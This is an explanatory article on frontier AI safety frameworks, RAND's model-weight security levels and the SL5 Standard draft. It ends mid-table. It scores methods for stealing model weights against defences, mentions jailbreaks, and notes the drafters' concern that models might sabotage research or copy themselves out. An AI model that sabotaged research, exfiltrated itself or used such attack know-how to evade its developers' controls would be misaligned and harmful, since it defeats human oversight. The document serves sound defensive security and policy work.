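# Linking model-weight security levels and safety levels to capability thresholds for AI deployment decisions

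## What the rule says and where it came from

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the abilities it would consider dangerous in one of its models and says what it will do if a model acquires one. The frameworks cover frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Most frameworks tie each dangerous ability to two kinds of protection. Security safeguards keep people from stealing the model, and deployment safeguards limit what people can do with it while the developer runs it for them. A developer that lacks the protection its framework requires has to delay the model's release, the next round of training, or both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such frameworks since 2023, at first as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since borrowed parts of them.

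### Model weights and why theft matters

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Once training ends, anyone who loads the weights onto suitable chips can run the model. Customers of the big companies normally don't receive the weights. They send a request through an app or a programming interface, and the developer's machines compute the answer and send back only that.

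That arrangement gives the developer a good deal of control. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These safeguards are imperfect because users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. But a jailbreak happens on the developer's machines, so staff can notice it, fix the weakness and block the customer.

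None of these controls work on a stolen copy. Refusals come from training, and a thief can train them away. The screening software stays on the developer's servers. The developer cannot see what the thief asks, has no account to close, and cannot get the copy back. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a language model from Meta that spread online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

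RAND's report covers only the weights, although a developer also has source code, training data and a model architecture (the structure of the model before training) to protect. It focuses on weights mainly because training a model costs far more than running a stolen one. The weights are the product of the computing power, data and accumulated methods used in training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. That figure excludes the difficulty of obtaining chips, but renting chips to run a model is a far smaller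 undertaking than training one.

Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Most staff who work with a model also never need to read the whole file.

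All this applies only to developers that keep their weights private. As RAND noted, guarding a model's weights is pointless once the company has published them. Anyone can then do what a thief could have done, so openly releasing a dangerous model raises much the same problem as having it stolen.

### The rule and its parts

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, stated the rule in general terms in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment and called it an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Such a rule has four parts: a capability threshold, a security level for the weights, a set of deployment safeguards, and a decision about what to do while a safeguard is missing.

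Karnofsky considered the case of a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a founding text of the scheme, that someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already. The worry is that future models might supply that expertise to people who lack it.

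The threshold, which Karnofsky called a tripwire, is the ability to give interactive advice good enough that a malicious person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that only repeats textbook content does not meet this threshold, so its developer does not have to add safeguards. Karnofsky left the meaning of "catastrophically" open, although the threshold depends heavily on it. He wrote that whether the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on which weapons count and how much risk they pose.

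Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from the released version. A model that refused nearly everything would meet this requirement, but nobody would want to use it. Getting a model to reliably refuse harmful requests while still answering the rest was an open problem when Karnofsky wrote.

The developer may also store the weights only where a terrorist, acting alone or in an organisation, would be highly unlikely to obtain them. As is typical of the whole scheme, this standard describes security by naming an attacker. RAND's five security levels do the same, and each is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below. Karnofsky's example leaves out states, presumably because a government with a weapons programme has its own experts.

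Neither safeguard can replace the other. Even if no customer can jailbreak a model, someone who steals the weights can retrain it to remove its protections, and securing the weights does not stop a customer from getting harmful answers by asking for them.

In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot provide the required safeguards should neither deploy the model nor store it. Because a company can hardly plan to delete a model it has just paid to train, he added that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. METR's earlier version, from 2023, was a little less strict and more precise about which failure leads to which consequence. If a developer could not prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and avoid developing further models with such abilities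 until its security was adequate. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, later adopted the same division in its framework, which restricts deployment when deployment safeguards are missing and pauses development when security is missing. The division is sound because withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it but doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights.

In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked the ability in his example. By May 2025 Anthropic was less sure, and it switched on the stricter safeguards it had prepared for a model with that ability. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So in the first big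 test of the rule, the developer had to act without a firm answer either way on whether the "if" condition was met, even though that looks like a yes-or-no question.

### When the rule applies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of "merely possessing" one. Possession is risky because someone might steal the model, or the model might escape human control during internal use. The policy therefore listed one set of measures Anthropic needed to store a model's weights and another it needed to let anyone use the model, inside or outside the company.

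A rule can therefore take effect at several points in a model's life. External deployment makes a model available to people outside the company, whether to the general public or to a handful of trusted testers. Internal deployment confines it to the company's own staff. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also singles out high-risk internal deployment, in which staff use the model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. What Google DeepMind requires for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold, depends on the kind of threshold and on the point reached:

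| Point in the model's life | Threshold for CBRN weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | Threshold for automating or accelerating AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Security | Security |
| Ordinary internal use | Security | Security |
| High-risk internal use | Security | Security and deployment safeguards |
| External deployment | Security and deployment safeguards | Security and deployment safeguards |

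"Security" here means either the level that Google DeepMind recommends for the threshold or other protection that the company judges adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The two right-hand columns differ because the harms would occur in different places. A terrorist needs access to the model, so safeguards on use can wait until outsiders get it. A model that speeds up AI research would be used inside the company, so safeguards that began at release would come too late. Google DeepMind does not require extra safeguards against employees who might misuse a model to make weapons, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. METR and Anthropic were stricter in 2023, when both counted internal users among the people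 a developer has to guard against.

OpenAI's requirements depend on the severity of the threshold a model reaches. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold needs security controls while OpenAI develops it and deployment safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

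This distinction began to matter in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Work involving Astra now required the company's strictest security, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed suspended until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold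 alone does not explain the slowdown. Still, OpenAI held back training and internal testing partly because of a model that no customer could yet use.

### Origins and spread

The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, which credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the idea's content and design. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own general account, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL), each a set of safeguards for models of a given degree of danger, on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It acknowledged at the time that the analogy was weak in one respect, because the pathogens in the top biosafety levels already exist, whereas nobody had yet built a model that would call for the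 higher AI levels. The company therefore defined only the next level and promised to define each later one before it was needed.

METR wanted the scheme to appeal both to people who thought AI was extremely dangerous and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since a developer would slow down only if tests found a dangerous ability. It also wrote that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

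People dispute how firmly the early policies bound developers to stop. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its progress outran its safeguards. METR's text contained an exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, and told its employees, its board and state authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, and that regulators could later build on practices the companies had tried out. He led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which loosened the company's commitment to stop, so he is not a neutral source. But METR's exception supports his account, and he concedes that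 Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly.

OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, among them Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax; of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

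The twelve vary in how much of the rule they contain. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, security for weights in eleven and capability thresholds in nine. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six have all five elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR counted generously, crediting the chipmaker NVIDIA with conditions for halting development based on a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The count also predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

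The early frameworks had no common measure of security. In 2023 Anthropic promised that at its next safety level, non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense, but outsiders had little way to compare this with another company's promise. RAND wrote its 2024 report partly to fill that gap. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and argued that such policies work only if companies, governments and other interested parties share an understanding of how much security a given set of measures provides. Companies have adopted RAND's security levels unevenly. Google DeepMind states its recommendations in those levels, and Magic, a small developer of coding models, based its planned measures on RAND's recommendations. G42 uses four numbered levels of its own, while xAI claims security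 sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" but gives no level.

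## The five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) derives its five security levels from a study of attackers. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists ways to steal a model's weights, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each method.

General guidance on computer security, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, increasingly lets each organisation set its own requirements, whereas RAND proposed fixed levels. RAND thought letting a company set its own requirements was reasonable when it mainly risks its own money, but less so when the public would bear much of the harm.

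### How the researchers reached their estimates

Most of the material came from interviews with 32 people: six government specialists in information security, six prominent experts from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies or similar organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31.) More than half had therefore worked at frontier AI developers. They knew what such companies could realistically do, but their number also gave the industry a large say in what counted as a reasonable measure.

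RAND thanked Paul Christiano as one of its experts, and Holden Karnofsky for help with editing, review and strategy. Both had helped develop if-then commitments, so the scale and the policies that use it came partly from the same people.

The researchers also reviewed academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and news coverage, mainly to support their claims and find real cases. They listed an attack method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to become practical. They needed the last criterion for several attacks specific to AI, which had little track record in 2024.

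Experts first estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The researchers turned these estimates into tentative scores, revised them after showing them to the experts, and then held workshops where experts could argue over the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls its scores a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages. It disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

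### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
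| OC2 | Opportunistic attempt by a professional | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state or similar institution | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
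| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The classes rank operations rather than organisations. A low-priority attempt by a skilled criminal group is OC2, while a determined attempt by the same group is OC3. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year but reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. That frequency is plausible, since RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A promise to protect a model "against states" is therefore incomplete, because the protection needed depends on how badly a state wants the model.

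The budgets cover spending on the operation itself, not what the attackers already own. RAND warns against judging an attack by the price of its tools. A way to break into a web browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but an intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

OC3 includes both insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher with little money and perhaps no hacking skill, and outsiders, such as a crime syndicate with plenty of both. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so RAND's recommendations for stopping OC3 include both sets.

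### The methods of attack

The list contains 38 methods, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Four of the categories belong to ordinary computer security:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- misusing the login details of people who have access
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for example because a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere

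The other five categories cover weaknesses specific to AI; eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks; physical intrusion; compromised suppliers; and human intelligence. The AI category includes attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers, without accessing the stored file. Physical intrusion extends to a military takeover of the site. Human intelligence includes recruiting or coercing employees and pressure on the company itself, for instance from an investor.

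Many successful attacks exploit mundane failures. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password-storage company, where a breach began on an employee's personal computer through a flaw that a software update had fixed more than two years earlier. Intruders have also got into American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, even though both had invested heavily in security.

A security level depends on the weakest route to the weights, so a company cannot make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. Excellent network security does not protect the weights if a careless supplier can read them or an employee with access decides to sell them.

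### How likely each attacker is to succeed

Each method has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

The score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. If a method targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the researchers assume that the company has that defence. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that the attacker has at least a 60 percent chance of stealing the model.

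These scores from RAND's assessment illustrate where the differences are. A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has yet found or dealt with.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
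| Having zero-days available in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network isolated from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Even an amateur has about a 50 percent chance of breaking into neglected software. Bribery becomes a serious threat at OC3, where its chance of success rises from at most 20 percent to between 60 and 80 percent. Few attackers other than states have a large stock of zero-days, and only the strongest state operations are likely to get into an isolated network.

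Ten of the 38 attack methods score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. A company that moves from SL2 to SL3 thus has to defend against almost twice as many methods. OC5 adds only one method to the OC4 list, but the number of methods with a better than 80 percent chance of success rises from nine to 20.

Nine methods score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5. Four of them involve physical intrusion, and two more involve planting agents or gaining leverage over the company. To protect against states, a developer therefore has to examine its buildings, job applicants and investors as well as its software. RAND gives the number of such methods as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, so readers should not treat the scores as precise measurements.

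The scores also helped determine the security level at which each measure starts. If a method first scores above 1 for OC4, measures against it start at SL4. This rule has a weakness, because a score of 1 can still mean a chance of nearly 20 percent, and RAND notes that repeated attempts make eventual success more likely. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and ten groups try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This figure is for completing one step against a poorly protected company, so the danger to a well-defended one would be smaller. Still, a method that is "infeasible" for one criminal group may be feasible for criminals as a whole.

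RAND applied the rule flexibly, adjusting where it placed measures over several rounds of expert comment, partly because a good defence needs some redundancy and because measures affect one another.

### From attackers to security levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the class of attacker it is meant to stop. A system is at SL3 if it would probably stop OC3 operations, whatever combination of measures its owner uses. The definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, while a system qualifies for SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it would stop most OC5 operations.

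Because these definitions don't specify what a company should buy or build, RAND wrote a benchmark for each level that lists the measures it considers the minimum for meeting the goal. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. The benchmarks cover training, research, internal use, public access through the developer's servers, and copies of the model that another organisation runs on its own premises.

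**SL1** describes a company that makes sensible use of modern commercial products. Staff need a second form of identification to log in to sensitive accounts, and they normally install software updates within two weeks. Only relevant groups of employees can access the weights, and the system logs their access. The security team may be one person. According to RAND, this reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

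**SL2** consists mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. The weights are encrypted and stored on servers, never on laptops, and the company monitors its network for unauthorized copies. Employees need a physical security key to work with the weights. An accredited outside firm tests the defences, and qualified staff are on call at all hours. But researchers may copy the weights to another server if it meets the same requirements, and the whole relevant development team can have access. SL2 does not aim to stop dishonest employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at this level.

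**SL3** largely removes the need to trust individual employees with the weights. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. They use the model through restricted interfaces, which RAND suggests building in one of three ways. The interface can allow only approved operations, such as sending in text and receiving text back. It can let researchers run any code but severely limit how much data comes out. Or researchers can work freely with the weights in a room with no outside connections, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

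The benchmark caps the number of people with the more flexible kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may have the ability to copy them. Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Employees undergo background checks, with extensive screening every six months for those who have access to the weights or other sensitive systems. A well-funded outside team attacks the system using employee logins and full knowledge of its design.

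The limit on output works because frontier models are so large. A researcher with a quota of one gigabyte a month would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But a thief may not need the whole file, because compressed or partial copies can remain useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full model. Its illustrative numbers are not quite consistent. Fifty researchers, each using their full monthly quota, could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model, yet the same passage suggests a combined limit of less than 1 percent a year.

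These restrictions also hinder research. Many existing research tools and workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), give researchers full access to the weights and would need to change to meet the SL3 benchmark.

**SL4** is designed on the assumption that attackers can defeat ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, with simple, specialised hardware at every connection to the outside. Physical limits on those connections cap total output, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL3, such limits apply only to some interfaces.

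RAND also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts and processes data only inside a sealed area. In the recommended design, the area runs only approved code and outputs the model's answers but never the weights. The experts strongly favoured this technology, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips lacked protection against physical attack and were not ready for large-scale use.

SL4 also requires organisational changes. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers. It can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones. The company bans phones near the weights, vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its employees. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

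**SL5** keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. No more than 50 gigabytes of data of any kind may leave that network each month. For serving users, RAND proposes sealed devices that can run and adjust a model but cannot release its weights. Organisations already protect important cryptographic keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no such device for AI. Armed guards protect the site, nobody may work on the system alone, and senior executives receive personal protection. Security rules take priority over getting a broken service back online.

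The benchmarks also require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail, and testers count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises because stronger attackers probably know of more flaws that defenders haven't discovered.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the missing measures might take about five years to develop. The later SL5 Standard is an attempt to spell out the requirements in more detail.

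RAND also listed eight more basic but urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented at the time, including central storage, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces and insider threat programmes. Most of these belong to the SL3 benchmark. The companies could complete most of them within about a year if they prioritised them.

### Limits of a scale based on expert judgement

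Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, much of the expense of the higher levels is unnecessary, but if the second is right, no company can honestly promise SL5. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between these positions, and its published scores do not show how far apart the experts were.

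Two of the most disputed measures are central to the scheme. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limiting output. Supporters thought limits would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate users, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security, so it is hard to tell how much protection a company loses by leaving one out.

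Evidence about the strongest attackers is scarce. Many of RAND's national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks they know of. Most persistent intruders also go undetected for years. A developer that has seen no theft therefore cannot conclude that it is at SL4. The researchers thought they had probably missed some attack methods, so the scores could well understate the danger. They also generally assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use its powers against it would find it harder to protect its weights.

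The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly: all five attacks specific to AI, plus password cracking and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). AI could also change who belongs in which class. An operation counts as OC3 if it is comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals, even if software does most of that work, so one person with a model that is good at hacking might mount an attack that used to take a team. The definition of SL3 would stay the same, but a company would have to expect many more OC3 attackers.

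Because of these uncertainties, a completed checklist does not prove that a system has reached the corresponding level. RAND states that its benchmarks are neither a full standard nor a compliance regime, and expected to correct them over time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary of the work from Irregular, the security company now run by RAND co-author Dan Lahav, also calls the benchmarks preliminary and says that they "roughly achieve" each level. A developer might complete the SL3 list and still leave a forgotten copy of the weights on an unprotected server. Another might meet the goal with different measures. The benchmarks are better at revealing shortcomings, since a company that consistently falls short of one has good reason to doubt that it has reached the level.

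### Which models need which level

RAND left companies and governments to decide which level on the scale a particular model needs, and described a lively debate about how much security different models require, if any. It listed several factors to consider: what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere. These factors can conflict. For example, a model might be able to help with something dangerous but add little to what a freely available model already offers.

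The researchers were mainly concerned with future models. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, discussed an earlier version of it in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He thought it plausible that models would become significant for national security within two years, for instance because they might be misused to develop biological weapons. But he did not specify which security level such models would require. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on the know-how behind AI systems, also leaves organisations to decide what deserves protection.

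RAND suggested that developers could eventually use the scale to choose security measures according to each model's assessed risk, as methods for judging whether a model endangers society improved. Those methods were still immature in 2024. A developer could also apply the measures by default to any potentially risky model that nobody had yet assessed.

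## How a security level becomes a list of controls

A security level describes the attackers a system should withstand, but engineers need concrete instructions, such as how many people must approve copying the weights or what may connect to the building's network. Governments and industry bodies have written such instructions for decades to protect things other than AI, and most attempts to list the controls for an AI security level adapt that work.

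### Existing standards and their gaps

The main American source is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts controls into families, such as access control and personnel security. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One, for instance, requires two people to approve sensitive actions but lets the organisation decide which actions count. Users usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay then adapts the selection to a particular purpose by filling in blanks and adding guidance.

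Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets rules for the secure facilities in which American agencies handle some of their most sensitive intelligence. Its technical standards cover walls, alarms, entrances and protection against eavesdropping. ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. Under it, a company identifies its risks, decides how to treat them and reviews the results. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording where software came from and checking that nobody altered it along the way.

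In October 2024, Anthropic cited ISO 27001 and SLSA in its plans for the security half of ASL-3, the safety level it was then preparing for. The SL5 Standard, a 2026 draft for defending against the most capable states, builds on SP 800-53 and ICD 705 instead.

All four standards leave gaps when applied to AI models. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages risk, so complying with it doesn't establish which attackers the company can stop. Open Security Architecture, a project that maps security standards onto one another, found that SP 800-53 only partly covers the integrity of AI models. The catalogue has no specific requirement to sign a model cryptographically or to detect tampering with its weights, and no controls written for the interfaces through which customers query a model. It includes a control against smuggling data out, but not the idea of capping how much data can leave, which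 would make weights harder to steal because they are so large.

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, which will cover model weights among other components. The project was first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, but NIST has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". An outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January assumes that the systems need only the moderate baseline. NIST may choose a stricter baseline for frontier models, but a company that followed this outline would start well below the level the SL5 Standard assumes.

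### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, made the first public attempt to turn RAND's highest level into an overlay. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, that drew on about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, with a warning that being listed does not mean endorsement.

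For each control, it reproduces NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. For example, it fills in the blank in the control on two-person approval by requiring that approval for operations on protected models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must hold the highest of five vetting grades.

The draft has 43 controls in 10 families. Nearly half are in two families, with 11 for protecting systems and communications and nine for supply chains. Ten controls mostly refer the reader to another NIST publication, SP 800-161, for guidance on suppliers. A company that implemented all 43 would still not be at SL5, because the draft is a partial overlay. The complete version will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which the companion website *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the standard for cloud providers that handle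 secret information.

The standard specifies how to protect "covered models", meaning models that pass the capability threshold the developer has set for SL5. The developer therefore decides when the protections apply. The standard is designed mainly for a company close to automating AI research entirely. Besides the weights, it covers research secrets, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out as critical assets, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

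The requirements fall into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

**Network.** Covered models are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Separate offices and data centres can share this network through encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train, run or study a model. Only tested and signed code can run in the enclaves, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclaves in confined environments, which allows some quick trial and error.

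Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The limit is supposed to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the intrusion. The draft sets no figure, but the choice matters a great deal. At RAND's benchmark of 50 gigabytes a month, a thief would need 40 months to remove a two-terabyte model, or four months if a compressed copy a tenth of the size were good enough.

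Each enclave must also fit in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Staff must carry larger data transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. These rules may make it impossible to spread one training run across several sites, because the computers in a run normally exchange updates constantly. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest physically delivering the updates once a day.

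The isolated network has no part that the public can reach, so a company could not serve customers from it. The draft supports training and internal use, whereas RAND's benchmark also allowed a connection for serving users. Under the draft as written, a company could use a model that must stay at SL5 internally but could not release it.

**Physical.** Everything on the isolated network sits in "red zones", which follow a selection of the ICD 705 rules. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors to stop people from following others in. The zones need shielding because electronic equipment gives off faint signals from which a listener can sometimes recover data. Racks that process covered models also need their own shielding, specified to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. ICD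 705 was not written for data centres on this scale, and the drafters think it may need an update.

**Machine.** The chips that run a model must protect it even from the server they sit in. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts the results before anything else can read them. Current products fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attack. Today's chips also do not stop an intruder from combining several approved operations that are harmless on their own to leak the weights.

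**Personnel.** Staff fall into five grades according to their access. All fill in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company rechecks them every 18 months in the lowest grade and every 13 months in the highest. Only the highest grade may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The drafters doubt that this is enough, because a private company cannot consult intelligence files, and they leave open whether SL5 is achievable without government help in vetting.

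**Supply chain.** Companies must inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeits, and check outside training data for material planted to corrupt a model. They must hold new data in a separate area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. No known screening method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

The drafters also count the models as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. They expect defences against states to help counter this threat, but have left measures specific to it for a later version.

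Under ICD 705, a government body accredits each facility. The draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. This question is serious for any rule that makes release or further training conditional on reaching a security level, because the company that wants to proceed would also judge whether it has reached that level.

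### The ASL-3 list

Anthropic's October 2024 plan lists 17 security measures aimed mainly at attackers less capable than the strongest states. Many were already in place, and Anthropic described the list as non-binding. Many of the measures, including prompt software updates, central logs, vetted suppliers and outside testers, would be familiar to any well-run technology company. The less common measures Anthropic planned include planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

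| Area | Anthropic's ASL-3 plan (2024) | SL5 Standard draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
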